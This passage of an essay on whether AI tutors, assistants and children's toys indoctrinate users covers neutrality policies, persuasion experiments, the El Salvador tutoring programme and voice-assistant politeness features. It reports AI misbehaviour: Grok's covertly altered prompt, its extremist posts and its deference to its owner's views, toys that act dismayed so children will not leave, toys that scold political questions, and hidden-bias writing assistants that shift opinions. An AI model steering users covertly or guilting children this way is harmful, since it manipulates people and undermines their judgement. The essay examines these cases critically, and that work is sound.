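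One trait that Anthropic published for Claude is more troubling. In conversations that might involve biases, Claude is meant to believe that "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives" and to present objective data without suggesting that anyone needs to change their mind.

There is a good case for political neutrality. An assistant that millions of people consult could do real harm by deciding whose opinions need improving, and it might challenge some opinions more often than others. Most adults who ask for a summary of a tax bill don't want help with their personal development. Neutrality also rules out pressure that would count as indoctrination under the method test.

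But a pupil who has learned to dismiss everyone on the other side will probably dismiss the data as well. An assistant that never challenges her leaves her as closed-minded as before. This is closer to a failure to educate than to indoctrination, since the assistant neither taught her to dismiss people nor praised her for it. Standley (2025), in *On the Special Epistemic Obligations of the Educator*, takes it as uncontroversial that educators should encourage students to be open to revising their beliefs when the evidence demands it.

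A teacher can push students to challenge their perspectives without pushing them towards his own. McAvoy describes Mr Ford, whose class has spent two weeks on gun laws and is evenly split over banning assault rifles. When a student asks what he thinks, he doesn't reveal that he opposes the ban, and instead asks someone from each side to give the best argument for the view they reject. There is some evidence that this kind of teaching works. Heterodox Academy's account of Hess and McAvoy's study reports that students in the best discussion classes were much more likely than those in lecture classes to say it was important to consider other points of view. However, the classes may have differed in other ways, and students who say other views matter may not listen to them in practice.

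The published trait does not distinguish between promoting a view and inviting someone to examine her own. That simplification may be tolerable for a general assistant, but an AI tutor needs the distinction, because a pupil whose tutor never asks Mr Ford's question may finish the year knowing more facts but no better able to weigh them.

### When people think the AI is biased

Users respond to an AI's reputation as well as to its answers. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves affordable housing or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Participants discussed one such belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had told ChatGPT to persuade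 them of the economists' view while remaining truthful.

Beforehand, the researchers randomly divided people into four groups. The first read nothing. The second read a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts. The third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favoured by the party they opposed. The fourth read the same message with details about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and saw a photo of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photo of him with Trump. All of these details were accurate, but the researchers showed each side only those likely to annoy it.

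Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points among people who had read no message. It fell by 0.93 points, about 23% less, among those who had read about slanted training data, and by 0.86 points, about 28% less, among those who had also read about Altman. With no message, 34.4% of people abandoned their belief completely, compared with 22.1% with the strongest message. The general caution made no detectable difference.

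People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret as partisans defending their side. Some of that arguing may have been healthy scrutiny, but the AI made the same kind of claims to the other groups, and the warning left more people holding beliefs that economists reject. It worked a little like the insulating warnings that Ranalli describes, by giving people a reason to resist a source before they had heard it. It was far weaker, though, since people still moved more than two-thirds as far as they would have without the warning.

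If a reputation for bias reduces an AI's influence, a reputation for neutrality probably protects or increases it. The experiment didn't test this directly, because no participants read a message praising ChatGPT's balance. It also covered only one short conversation with one model. But most people in the group that read no message had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, and they were the easiest to persuade.

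A reputation for neutrality can therefore make a bias more effective. Suppose the leaning assistant is consistently balanced about abortion, guns and taxes, and its developer publishes its high score on a neutrality test. Users reasonably come to trust it on politics. Its accidental lean on the voting age, which the test didn't cover, will then persuade more of them than it would if they suspected the assistant of bias. A company that wanted to promote one view would also have a reason to be fair about everything else.

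Users can't easily tell whether an AI is as neutral as its reputation, since Rathje and colleagues' participants thought the sycophantic chatbots were the unbiased ones. The usual disclaimer that AI can make mistakes may not help much if it works no better than the general caution did. It would be more useful to tell users which topics the developer tested, in which country's politics, and which way the answers leaned.

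### Who decides which questions are open

Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", also made neutrality a condition of selling language models to the US government. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a December 2025 Reuters report that the government would require companies to measure political bias in the models they sell to it.

The order's two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, can conflict. If the evidence on rent control is as strong as economists think, truth-seeking requires a model to say so, but a politician who campaigns for rent control will call that answer partisan. An official needs something like Hand's criterion or one of its rivals to decide who is right, and the choice of criterion affects the result. The order's title doesn't inspire confidence that officials will choose impartially, since "woke" refers to only one side's bias.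 A progressive government could write an equally one-sided order about conservative bias.

Developers also choose between these criteria, but not consistently. Anthropic asks for several perspectives where there is no consensus, which resembles the behavioural criterion, but one of its traits refers to issues on which reasonable people can disagree, which is Hand's criterion. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so somebody has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. It drew many of its test topics from the platforms of the main US parties, much as Hess and McAvoy would, so a question that neither party raises is less likely to be tested.

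Even a neutral-sounding question can take a side. One of OpenAI's examples of a mildly slanted prompt asks why conservatives oppose immigrants coming from the southern border, which assumes that they oppose the immigrants rather than, say, illegal entry. Another asks for the biggest costs of an open border with Mexico, which suggests that the border is open. A model that answers either question as asked accepts one side's description of the dispute.

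*A Contractualist Approach to Politicized Education* (Pike, 2023) discusses the objection that neutral teaching is impossible. Teachers can't teach every fact, so even a teacher who sticks to facts has to choose which ones matter. People also praise neutrality when it keeps their opponents' values out of the classroom and condemn it when it excludes their own. The literary theorist Stanley Fish concludes that nobody is ever neutral and that appeals to neutrality are only tactics.

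Pike thinks this is too cynical, because he has had teachers who sincerely tried not to indoctrinate him. He would judge each departure from neutrality by the burdens it places on students, teachers and others. McAvoy, following the political theorist Amy Gutmann, holds that public schools shouldn't favour a party but may teach against racism, because racism undermines the political equality that democracy depends on.

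Treating a question as open is a stance, as the objection says, but that doesn't make every such stance equally arbitrary. A developer that treats the shape of the Earth as settled and the voting age as open can give reasons for both decisions, and outsiders can dispute them. Harder cases arise when a developer mistakes its own opinion for a settled matter. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020), a reply to Hand, warns that teachers often make this mistake about moral standards, and that their pupils then risk indoctrination. Pupils may at least meet another teacher who treats different questions as settled. An assistant's users all get the same division between settled and open questions, and they may not know the developer has made one unless it publishes a list of the questions it treats as settled.

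## Assistants trained or instructed to promote particular views

A church may want an assistant that teaches its doctrine, and a government may want one that supports its authority. *Steering* means training or instructing an AI to move users toward views that someone else has chosen. Steering is open if the assistant tells users which views it promotes, and hidden if the instruction or training target is secret. The leaning assistant's preference for votes at 16 isn't steering, because nobody chose it, but a pupil could absorb it just as easily.

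### Grok's changed instructions

On 14 May 2025, xAI's assistant Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

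People noticed this hidden steering within hours because it was clumsy. An instruction that took effect only when someone asked about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

In early July, xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized four days later and blamed a separate update, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones. The instructions xAI identified included ones telling Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering.

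Someone chose those instructions, but it seems unlikely that anyone at xAI wanted users to admire Hitler. The company told the system what tone to take, and the system picked up the opinions from other people's posts. This lack of intent may not excuse xAI under Peterson's version of the intention test, since a reasonable developer would expect a system that copies the tone of X to copy some of its extremists. Publishing the prompt was of limited use, because few people who read the new line about political incorrectness could have predicted what the system would post.

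Later that month, users found that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. xAI said that when users asked the model for its own view, it looked up what the company or its owner might think. If so, Grok had come to lean towards its owner's politics without anyone instructing it to.

### A national tutor in El Salvador

Five months after the Hitler posts, xAI (2025) announced that it would bring Grok to over a million students in more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador within two years. Other countries have similar deals. Singer (2026) reports that Microsoft will equip and train over 200,000 people in the United Arab Emirates' schools and universities to use AI, and that a financial company in Kazakhstan arranged ChatGPT Edu for 165,000 educators.

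El Salvador's programme began before its agreement with xAI. Canal 12's *Banco Mundial destaca la inteligencia artificial en la educación* reports that it started with 10 schools in 2024. Infobae's *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (2026) reports President Nayib Bukele's claims that a pilot in 171 schools had grown to more than 1,000, and that every public school would have AI tutors within 18 months. In October 2026, Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* reported that the programme covered 1,000 schools and aimed to reach about 500,000 students, half the number in xAI's announcement.

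The government says that the results are promising. In June 2026, 1,198 pupils from the pilot schools took a version of PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, and their results were comparable with the German and Swedish averages. But *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (El Salvador in English, 2026), published on a site favourable to the government, names two suppliers besides Grok and reports Bukele's caution that the tutors do not deserve all the credit, because the schools received teacher training and other help at the same time. *Bukele troca Bitcoin por IA e cria política extrema* (Exame, 2026), which draws on reporting by *The Economist*, adds that the pupils were volunteers and that nobody has evaluated the programme independently. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well Grok teaches, and they do not measure whether it affects pupils'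 opinions.

Who controls the tutor matters more for indoctrination. The World Bank (2026) approved funding for a wider reform of grades 2 to 11, but Exame reports that the presidential palace runs the tutoring programme directly and that the education ministry has little access to the pilot schools. That leaves few officials able to object if someone changes the tutor's instructions.

There is no evidence that anyone has told the tutor to promote the government. It teaches maths, science and reading, which offer fewer opportunities for propaganda than history would. Reading lessons can still promote a view. The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025) notes that the government has banned inclusive language (wording meant to include all genders) from state schools. A tutor that followed the ban could mark such wording as a mistake, which would teach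 pupils one side of a political dispute as if it were a rule of grammar.

Infobae's *Estudiantes del sector público salvadoreño tendrán tutor gratuito con IA* (2026) reports that El Salvador's plan to give public-school students a free AI tutor includes regular audits. The stated aims of these audits are transparency and the security of pupils' data, so the auditors may never check for slanted answers.

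### China's content rules

China's government has put the views it favours into law. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI, which took effect that August. Article 4 requires companies that offer generative AI services to the public to uphold "core socialist values". It also forbids content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, along with more widely banned material such as incitement to ethnic hatred. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to test their models on one set of questions they should refuse and another they should answer.

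A public law can produce hidden steering in a particular conversation. Anyone can read the measures, but a pupil who asks about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and gets a refusal doesn't learn what the assistant would otherwise have told her. If it smoothly answers a different question, she may not realise that a rule affected the reply. This steering also closely fits Martin's account of indoctrination, since the state is using its authority to exempt certain beliefs from challenge.

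For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked Western and Chinese models, without mentioning ideology, to describe thousands of political figures, and then had each model judge how favourable its own description was. Western and Chinese models differed in whom they described favourably, and so did a single model when it answered in Chinese instead of English. Descriptions of critics of the Chinese government tended to be more favourable in English.

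The method can't show that creators put their ideology into the models, although the title suggests that they do. A Chinese model may differ from an American one because of the law, its raters or the text it learned from, and a single model also differs between languages, which suggests that the text matters a good deal. In *Propaganda is All You Need*, Kronlund-Drouault (2024) deliberately steered small models by training them on Marxist writing, and found that this changed how closely they associated words such as "fascism" and "capitalism". He chose these examples by hand and didn't test any users, so the study is weak evidence about influence, but it suggests that one person with a modest computer can attempt political steering.

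### An assistant that declares its faith

Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched in 2023, answers questions about Catholicism from Church documents and cites them. "Magisterium" is the Church's word for its teaching authority, so users can tell the assistant's viewpoint from its name. Such open steering is probably the easiest kind to defend.

A user can check an assistant's account of what the Church teaches about purgatory against the Church's documents, but can't check in the same way whether purgatory exists. The assistant passes the content test if it presents the doctrine as the Church's teaching, and fails if it presents it as settled fact. On Snook's definition, it is acceptable for its makers to hope that users will become Catholics, unless they want users to keep the faith whatever the evidence. To pass the method test, the assistant also has to respond properly when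 a user presses an objection. The outcome test would require finding out whether regular users still listen to Protestants and atheists.

Being open about doctrine isn't enough if the assistant misleads people in other ways. In April 2024, the organisation Catholic Answers launched "Father Justin", an AI character in a priest's collar that told some users it was a real priest. Catholic Answers removed the title and collar within days. Users knew which religion the character represented, but it invited them to trust it as a priest, which is the kind of deception that worries Marchegiani.

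A political campaign could be equally open. The campaign tutor would be an openly partisan assistant if it began each lesson by naming the group behind it and stating that group's position on the voting age. The table compares such assistants with the other two cases.

| | Intention test | Method test | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open steering | Indoctrination only if the maker wants the belief held whatever the evidence | Not indoctrination if the assistant answers objections honestly | Indoctrination if users stop listening to other views |
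| Hidden steering | Often indoctrination, though someone may secretly want only to persuade | Usually indoctrination: users cannot allow for the slant | Indoctrination if users stop listening to other views |
| Unplanned lean | Not indoctrination until someone foresees closed-minded users | Indoctrination if slanted wording or omissions do the persuading | Indoctrination if users stop listening to other views |

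An assistant that openly promotes a view passes all three tests if it deals honestly with objections and leaves its users willing to hear them. An assistant secretly instructed to make users dismiss the other side fails all three if it succeeds. The results differ most for an assistant that favors a view without anyone having planned it, because it may close people's minds before anyone knows about the bias.

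### Experiments with hidden bias

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues tested whether an AI could sway users who weren't told it was slanted. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. These people were about twice as likely as those without help to argue for the assistant's side, and their opinions in a later survey had shifted the same way.

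*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on 2,582 people. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty while an assistant that favoured one side suggested how to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most of them noticed neither the bias nor its influence. The suggestions moved people more than reading similar text did, so exposure to the arguments doesn't fully explain the effect. People may treat words they have accepted into their own essay as their own opinion. If so, the assistant influenced them partly by bypassing their judgement, much as leading questions can.

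In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. In one task, people gave opinions on little-known political topics before and after talking to it. In another, they acted as mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Supporters of both parties moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own. Those who knew more about AI moved somewhat less, but the relationship was weak.

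These experiments support the worry about method more than the worry about outcome. Participants changed their opinions after one short session, so their minds were hardly closed. Nobody tested whether they would have changed back as easily after hearing the opposing case.

### Whether disclosure is enough

If steering is wrong only because it is secret, telling users about it should solve the problem. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested how much difference telling users makes in a study of 3,208 Americans, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, a September 2026 preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

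In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle of the scale. Some people first read a general warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may select information to favour one side. In the second experiment, another group read the same warning plus a specific warning that this AI had instructions to persuade them, including which answer it would argue for.

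| Warning | Reduction in persuasion, in points out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General, housing policy | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| General, 15 political questions | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| General plus specific, 15 political questions | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |

Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48.1%, with an interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. When they combined the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.06 points, compared with an average shift of 8.42 points among people who read no warning. The figure of "one-half" therefore depends partly on how one averages two rather different experiments. A substantial part of the persuasion remained on either calculation.

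The researchers detected no advantage of the specific warning over the general one. This is surprising, because knowing which side an adviser is on seems much more useful than knowing that advisers can be biased. The intervals are wide, so the experiment may have missed a modest advantage. Or people may only need to consider that an AI might have a motive, and can then work out its position from what it argues.

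Other warnings have failed. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general caution had no detectable effect, perhaps because it described bias as something that happens despite designers' efforts, while Orchinik and Rand's warning described an AI that someone had told to persuade. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about their writing assistant's bias, either before or after they used it, and neither warning reduced its influence. People may find it easier to resist an AI's arguments than its suggestions for finishing their own sentences.

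A good warning would also make people resist bad arguments more than good ones. Orchinik and Rand did not test that. Their warnings didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally, which is reassuring, but someone could trust AI as much as before and still ignore a sound argument from the one they were warned about.

Even a warning that worked perfectly would not remove every problem with steering. Suppose the campaign tutor announces its purpose at the start of the year and then deflects every objection the pupil raises, as its prompt requires. She is no longer deceived, because she knows she is hearing one side. But she still doesn't hear the other side or get answers to her objections, and the tutor's makers still want her to believe their side whatever the evidence.

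Disclosing that an assistant is partisan helps adults more than pupils, because adults can switch to a different one. A seven-year-old may not understand what it means for a tutor to have instructions. A Belfast family knew that their daughter's school taught Christianity, and the UK Supreme Court still found indoctrination.

### Steering towards shared values

Some people would make an exception for values that nearly everyone accepts, such as honesty and tolerance. Training always favours some kinds of answer, so a developer that refuses to choose values lets its training text and raters determine them. Honesty also differs from a view on the voting age, because a pupil can't learn much about any subject from a tutor that is willing to lie. Tolerance protects the pupil's chance to hear from people who disagree with the tutor.

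Hand argues in *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018) that people who live together constantly risk conflict, because they have limited sympathy for each other and compete for scarce goods. Everyone therefore has a good reason to support rules against killing, stealing and lying. If that argument is sound, a teacher can aim to make pupils accept these rules without indoctrinating them by the method test, because the teacher can give them adequate reasons.

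The main difficulty is that people who endorse the same value often disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone favours tolerance, but some think it requires a religious school to employ a teacher who rejects the school's view of marriage, while others think it requires the state to leave the school alone. Raters can't reward "tolerant" answers without taking a position on cases like this. The developer then passes on its position under a name that hardly anyone opposes, and a pupil who disagrees may seem to be against tolerance itself. This is close to the moral warning Ranalli describes. China's core socialist values include freedom, equality and democracy, so a list of names settles little about what the values require.

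A developer can reduce the problem by training how the tutor behaves without trying to train what the pupil believes. An honest and tolerant tutor can admit its mistakes, quote its opponents fairly, and let the pupil question the value of tolerance or argue that lying is sometimes right. Some of the developer's views will still reach the pupil, because the developer has to decide what counts as fair.

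## Voice assistants, toys and companions that train children's manners and values

A tutor can invite a 14-year-old to question the value of tolerance, but a four-year-old can't yet weigh the reasons for saying "please". Parents use reminders and praise to teach her to say it anyway, until she does it without thinking. This is *habituation*, which means forming conduct or attitudes through repetition and reward before the learner can assess the reasons for them. A chatbot's makers may regret it if the chatbot gets around users' judgement by flattering them into an opinion, but those who build a machine to train a small child's manners intend it to work without her judgement, because she doesn't have much yet.

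### Rewards for saying "please"

Amazon and Google both announced features that encourage children to be polite in the spring of 2018. Some parents feared that children who gave orders to Alexa or Google Assistant all day would start giving orders to people. BBC's *Amazon Alexa to reward kids who say* reports that the research company ChildWise had warned that January about children who grow up barking orders at such devices.

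Magic Word, a feature in the free parental controls that Amazon (2018) began releasing on 9 May, praised children who said "please" when they asked Alexa a question. In an example from GeekWire, Alexa tells someone who asks politely for the capital of Nebraska that it is Lincoln, then adds "thanks for asking so nicely". Someone who forgets to say "please" still gets the answer.

Google's version, Pretty Please, arrived that November. Google gave much the same reason for it, which was to help parents encourage children who ask nicely. According to *7 ways the Google Assistant can help you survive the holidays* (Rincon, 2018), the assistant would often answer a "please" or "thank you" with its own thanks. *Will Alexa ruin your kids?* (University of Michigan, 2018) had described a stricter assistant that reminds children to say the magic word before it responds. Withholding help until a child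 says the right word puts pressure on her, whereas she loses nothing by ignoring praise.

Google had presented Pretty Please, which rewards politeness, as an option for families, but 9to5Google found that the company had switched it on for everyone, with no way to turn it off. The article's writer used to say "thank you" to silence his kitchen timer. When the assistant began answering with a chime and odd thanks, he got irritated and switched to "stop". Other users complained too. He is only one adult, but his case shows that rewarding politeness can train someone to be curt.

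Amazon kept its feature for years. It was part of the British launch of a children's speaker in 2021, and Amazon still promises in an undated guide for parents that Alexa will praise a child who says "thank you". It is less clear what the newest products do about manners. Business Today's *Amazon launches new Android tablets with Alexa+ AI, Google Play Store access*, from October 2026, lists a story-making tool and a dashboard for parents among the features of Amazon's children's tablets, but does not mention manners. Thurrott reports that Gemini is set to replace Google Assistant on home speakers, and Google tells parents that a child who could use the old assistant gets Gemini once the household upgrades.

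A language model might train manners without a separate feature. If its character training rewarded warmth, it may respond more warmly to a polite child than to a rude one, even if nobody set out to teach manners. It could also respond to the child's tone in every exchange, not just to one word, as Magic Word did. Parents would find this training in manners harder to notice and switch off.

### Do children talk to people as they talk to machines?

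The parents' worry and the companies' remedy both assume that children will come to talk to people the way they talk to machines. Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this with 22 children aged five to ten in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* They used an invented word, "bungo", so that the children could have learned it only in the experiment.

Each child first chatted with an animated character on a tablet. A hidden researcher supplied the character's lines, so it could talk more freely than the voice assistants of the time. The character explained that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. Fourteen children used the word as soon as the character slowed down, and the other eight used it after one to three reminders.

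Then the child talked to a second character, to a parent and to a researcher she had just met. Each slowed down at some point without mentioning the word. Parents tried it again at home, usually within a day.

| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A second character | 17 of 22 | 77% |
| A parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 | 68% |
| An unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 | 18% |
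| A parent, at home | 11 of 20 | 55% |

The children also used the word differently with different listeners. They said it matter-of-factly to the second character, but 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent made a game of it. One mother reported that her daughter tried it during a conversation with both parents, then laughed because her father didn't understand. Most children waited patiently for the researcher to finish a painfully slow question, though a few grinned at their parents as they did.

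This finding is some comfort to parents, since a child who orders Alexa about may know not to treat her teacher that way. But it also counts against using voice assistants to teach manners, because if children keep their habits with machines separate from their habits with strangers, a child who learns to say "please" to a smart speaker may not say it to a shopkeeper.

The experiment can't settle either point. It involved one session of about 46 minutes and a silly word that is neither polite nor rude. Every child met the researcher after the parent, so the children may have tired of the joke by then. The results from home come from parents' emails. The experiment also doesn't show how several years of giving orders to a speaker would affect children.

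Machines built to teach social behaviour may have larger effects. Hiniker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which children with autism spoke and interacted more with other people after spending time with a social robot. Newer evidence mostly concerns people's expectations. The 2026 studies by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people come to hold others to the standard of treatment they get from sycophantic AI, but those studies weren't about small children.

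The University of Michigan article reports that many psychologists doubted from the start that manners towards machines mattered much, and it suggests the issue may be a distraction.

### Courtesy to something that isn't a person

Another worry is that courtesy to machines teaches children to mistake them for people. In 2025, Google told parents that children under 13 would soon be able to use its Gemini app, and asked them to remind their children that Gemini isn't human and "can't think for itself or feel emotions" (9to5Google, *Gemini app coming soon to kids, parents can manage with Family Link*, 2025). Yet the phrase Google chose for Pretty Please, "thanks for asking so nicely", suggests a speaker who appreciated the child's manners.

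The second part of the objection is that we ask politely mainly because other people have feelings and aren't our servants, and this reason doesn't apply to a speaker. A child who learns polite words by practising on one might later realise this and conclude that manners were only ever a trick for getting a pleasant reply.

One can answer that children also practise on dolls, and nobody thinks this confuses them about what dolls are. The children in the bungo experiment were fairly clear about the difference between machines and people. Six of the 19 who did the exercise with their parents were surprised or sceptical when a parent slowed down, and one told her mother, "You're not a robot, mama!" Hiniker and colleagues conclude that children want to keep machines and people separate. They recommend that designers help, for example by giving the machine a robotic voice or having it answer personal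 questions in a way that reflects that it is a machine.

An assistant could follow that advice and still encourage manners. It might say "That was a polite way to ask", which praises the child without claiming to be grateful. Such wording would do little about a companion that acts as if it loves the child, because a child can know that her toy is a machine and still feel sorry for it.

### Judging a habit by what happens later

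The tests for indoctrination were designed for beliefs, and they fit habits badly. "Say please" isn't a claim, so the content test doesn't apply. The intention test seldom applies, because a mother who wants the habit to last rarely wants her daughter to keep it regardless of what she later learns about manners. For the outcome test, we would have to wait perhaps ten years to see whether the child can think about the habit at all. By the method test, every parent indoctrinates unless we make an exception for learners who can't yet assess reasons.

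Merry (2005), in *Indoctrination, Moral Instruction, and Nonrational Beliefs*, defends the exception by arguing that teaching a very young child to tell the truth and consider others does not violate her autonomy, because she is still far from autonomous. Without some initial commitments, children would have nothing to reason from or to doubt.

Merry draws on George Sher and William Bennett, who defend training children's characters by nonrational means. They argue that an adult can act for good reasons even if her desire to act that way first came from training, especially if she was trained to want to act on good reasons. They also think early training removes competing motives such as self-interest. Merry accepts most of this but sees a danger that some of the "obstacles" training removes may be reasons the child will need to make up her own mind.

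Merry distinguishes two kinds of *nonrational beliefs*. Some contradict known evidence, such as the belief that people can walk through solid objects. Others, such as a belief in reincarnation, can't be verified. Merry thinks someone can hold a belief of the second kind and still be autonomous, as long as she can reflect on why she holds it and is open to other people's reasoning. He thinks indoctrination leaves a person with "crippled reflective capacities" about a particular subject. In his view, how she later comes to hold a belief matters more than how she first acquired it.

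This suggests that it is acceptable for a machine to train a habit that a child can't yet assess, as long as she will later be able to examine the habit and drop it.

A child can examine a trained habit only if she can find out that someone trained it and why, and if the training has not made questioning it seem wicked or frightening. Dropping the habit may still have unpleasant consequences. A teenager who stops saying "please" will annoy people, but their annoyance is part of the reason for having manners. The condition rules out penalties that the machine adds to keep her from leaving.

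It is still a prediction about someone who is now four, but a developer can check part of it in advance by having testers play an older child who asks the machine why it praises her, or who stops being polite. Magic Word does well on the second check because Alexa keeps answering when the child is no longer polite.

Merry is optimistic about how children turn out. He doubts that people hold many beliefs firmly enough to count as indoctrinated, and points out that children rarely accept their parents' opinions uncritically if they have even a little exposure to other views. His argument depends on that exposure, and a child who takes most of her questions to one machine may have less of it than he assumed in 2005.

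### Manners, loyalty and doctrine

Teaching children to say "please" is clearly not indoctrination, because they can later question the habit. A ten-year-old can ask why people say it and get a sensible answer from almost anyone. She will also meet people who are kind without being formal, and may decide their way is better.

Training children to be loyal to a companion is harder to justify. Suppose a talking bear greets a child by name each morning, praises her for telling it her worries first and sulks when she plays with something else. The technique is the same as in teaching her to say "please", but the habit mainly benefits the company that sells the bear. Children do outgrow toys they once adored, which is a reason not to panic, but the talking bear discourages the child from putting it away, and an ordinary bear doesn't.

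In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of several toys that use language models to talk to children. Some of the toys acted dismayed when the tester said it was time to leave. Others would say where to find matches or knives, and one, a bear called Kumma, discussed sex in detail. Its maker, FoloToy, suspended sales. A few testers' conversations can't show how often children encounter any of this behavior. The answers about matches, knives and sex were a more urgent danger than the dismay, but the dismay is more relevant to indoctrination because it can make a child feel guilty for leaving.

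Merry thinks schools should teach children that racism is wrong, but he objects to teaching it by making them feel guilty about injustices they didn't commit. A child who abandons a "lonely" toy has even less reason to feel guilty, because the toy isn't lonely.

A toy can teach a religious habit with or without indoctrinating the child. Suppose a family buys a toy that says a bedtime prayer with their son. Merry would allow this, although nobody can verify that prayer has any supernatural effect. He also thinks parents owe their children some idea of what other people believe. If the boy asks what happens when people die, the toy could give his family's answer and add that other families think differently, or tell him to ask his parents. But if it tells him that God will punish him for missing a night, it trains the kind of fear that Merry says can paralyse a mind, and that fear may well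 last after he stops using the toy.

The same question applies to political habits, which at least one toy has already handled badly. In December 2025, NBC News reported on Miiloo, a talking toy from a Chinese manufacturer sold to American families for children as young as three. When testers asked whether Taiwan was a country, Miiloo said it was an inalienable part of China. When they asked why President Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh, a joke that China's censors suppress, it scolded them for disrespect.

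The claim about Taiwan could be less serious than the scolding. A child of three won't understand the claim, and she will probably hear the other side before she is old enough to care. The scolding teaches her that questions about a ruler are naughty, which she can learn without knowing who he is. It works like the moral warnings Ranalli describes, except that she doesn't yet have a belief for it to protect. But habituation takes repetition, so one reproach from a toy isn't enough, and nobody has studied whether children who own such toys absorb anything from them.

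### Who may decide

Parents have the best claim to authorise this sort of training. They are responsible for the child's upbringing, they can stop the training if it goes badly, and they will usually still be there to explain it when the child is older and asks why she had to say "please" to a smart speaker. But their consent covers only what they know about. Parents who buy a toy haven't agreed to let it teach their child about Taiwan, and PIRG found that parental controls on the toys it tested were limited or missing.

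Parents can't authorise everything, even when they know about it. Merry argues that parents' discretion has limits, because some upbringings leave children too frightened to think. If a father may not terrify his son into obedience, he also may not use a toy to do it.

A school needs its pupils to take turns and speak civilly, so it may reasonably use an assistant that encourages both. Hiniker and colleagues suggest that agents could teach children to put their feelings into words, ask clarifying questions and wait for a pause before speaking. These habits are easier to defend than most, because a child who has learned to listen and ask questions is better able to examine everything else she was taught, including by the school. A school should not train children to be loyal to its software supplier, because that loyalty doesn't help a class to run. Merry thinks parents may fairly ask who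 will introduce morally charged subjects and how.

Companies have no claim of their own to shape a child's character. They can offer a feature that parents choose, as Amazon did by putting Magic Word among its parental controls. Google went further by turning on Pretty Please for the whole household, with no way to turn it off. The stakes were trivial, but a company could just as easily train children to be loyal to a companion by default. Some firms have set limits voluntarily. In November 2025 Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with those characters.

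A state can restrict the methods that companies use on children, or it can choose the values that the machines pass on. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, restricts methods. An operator that knows a user is a minor must tell her that she is talking to an AI. In a long session, it must remind her of this at least every three hours and tell her to take a break. The law exempts simple voice-controlled speakers that don't keep up a relationship with the user or tend to stir her emotions, so it roughly distinguishes the old Alexa from the sulking bear. The reminder will do little for the youngest children, who seldom play with one toy for three hours and may not understand the message if they do.

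China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, come closer to doing both. The government's December 2025 draft required a guardian's consent before a minor could use an AI for emotional companionship. It also let guardians limit the time a child spent with the AI and block particular characters. But the draft required developers to train these systems on data that reflect core socialist values, so parents who blocked one character could only replace it with another trained on data reflecting the same values.

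## Measuring whether users can still change their minds

The outcome test, like Merry's condition for training habits, concerns whether someone can later reconsider. But most experiments on AI persuasion have measured only how much people's opinions changed.

### What before-and-after scores miss

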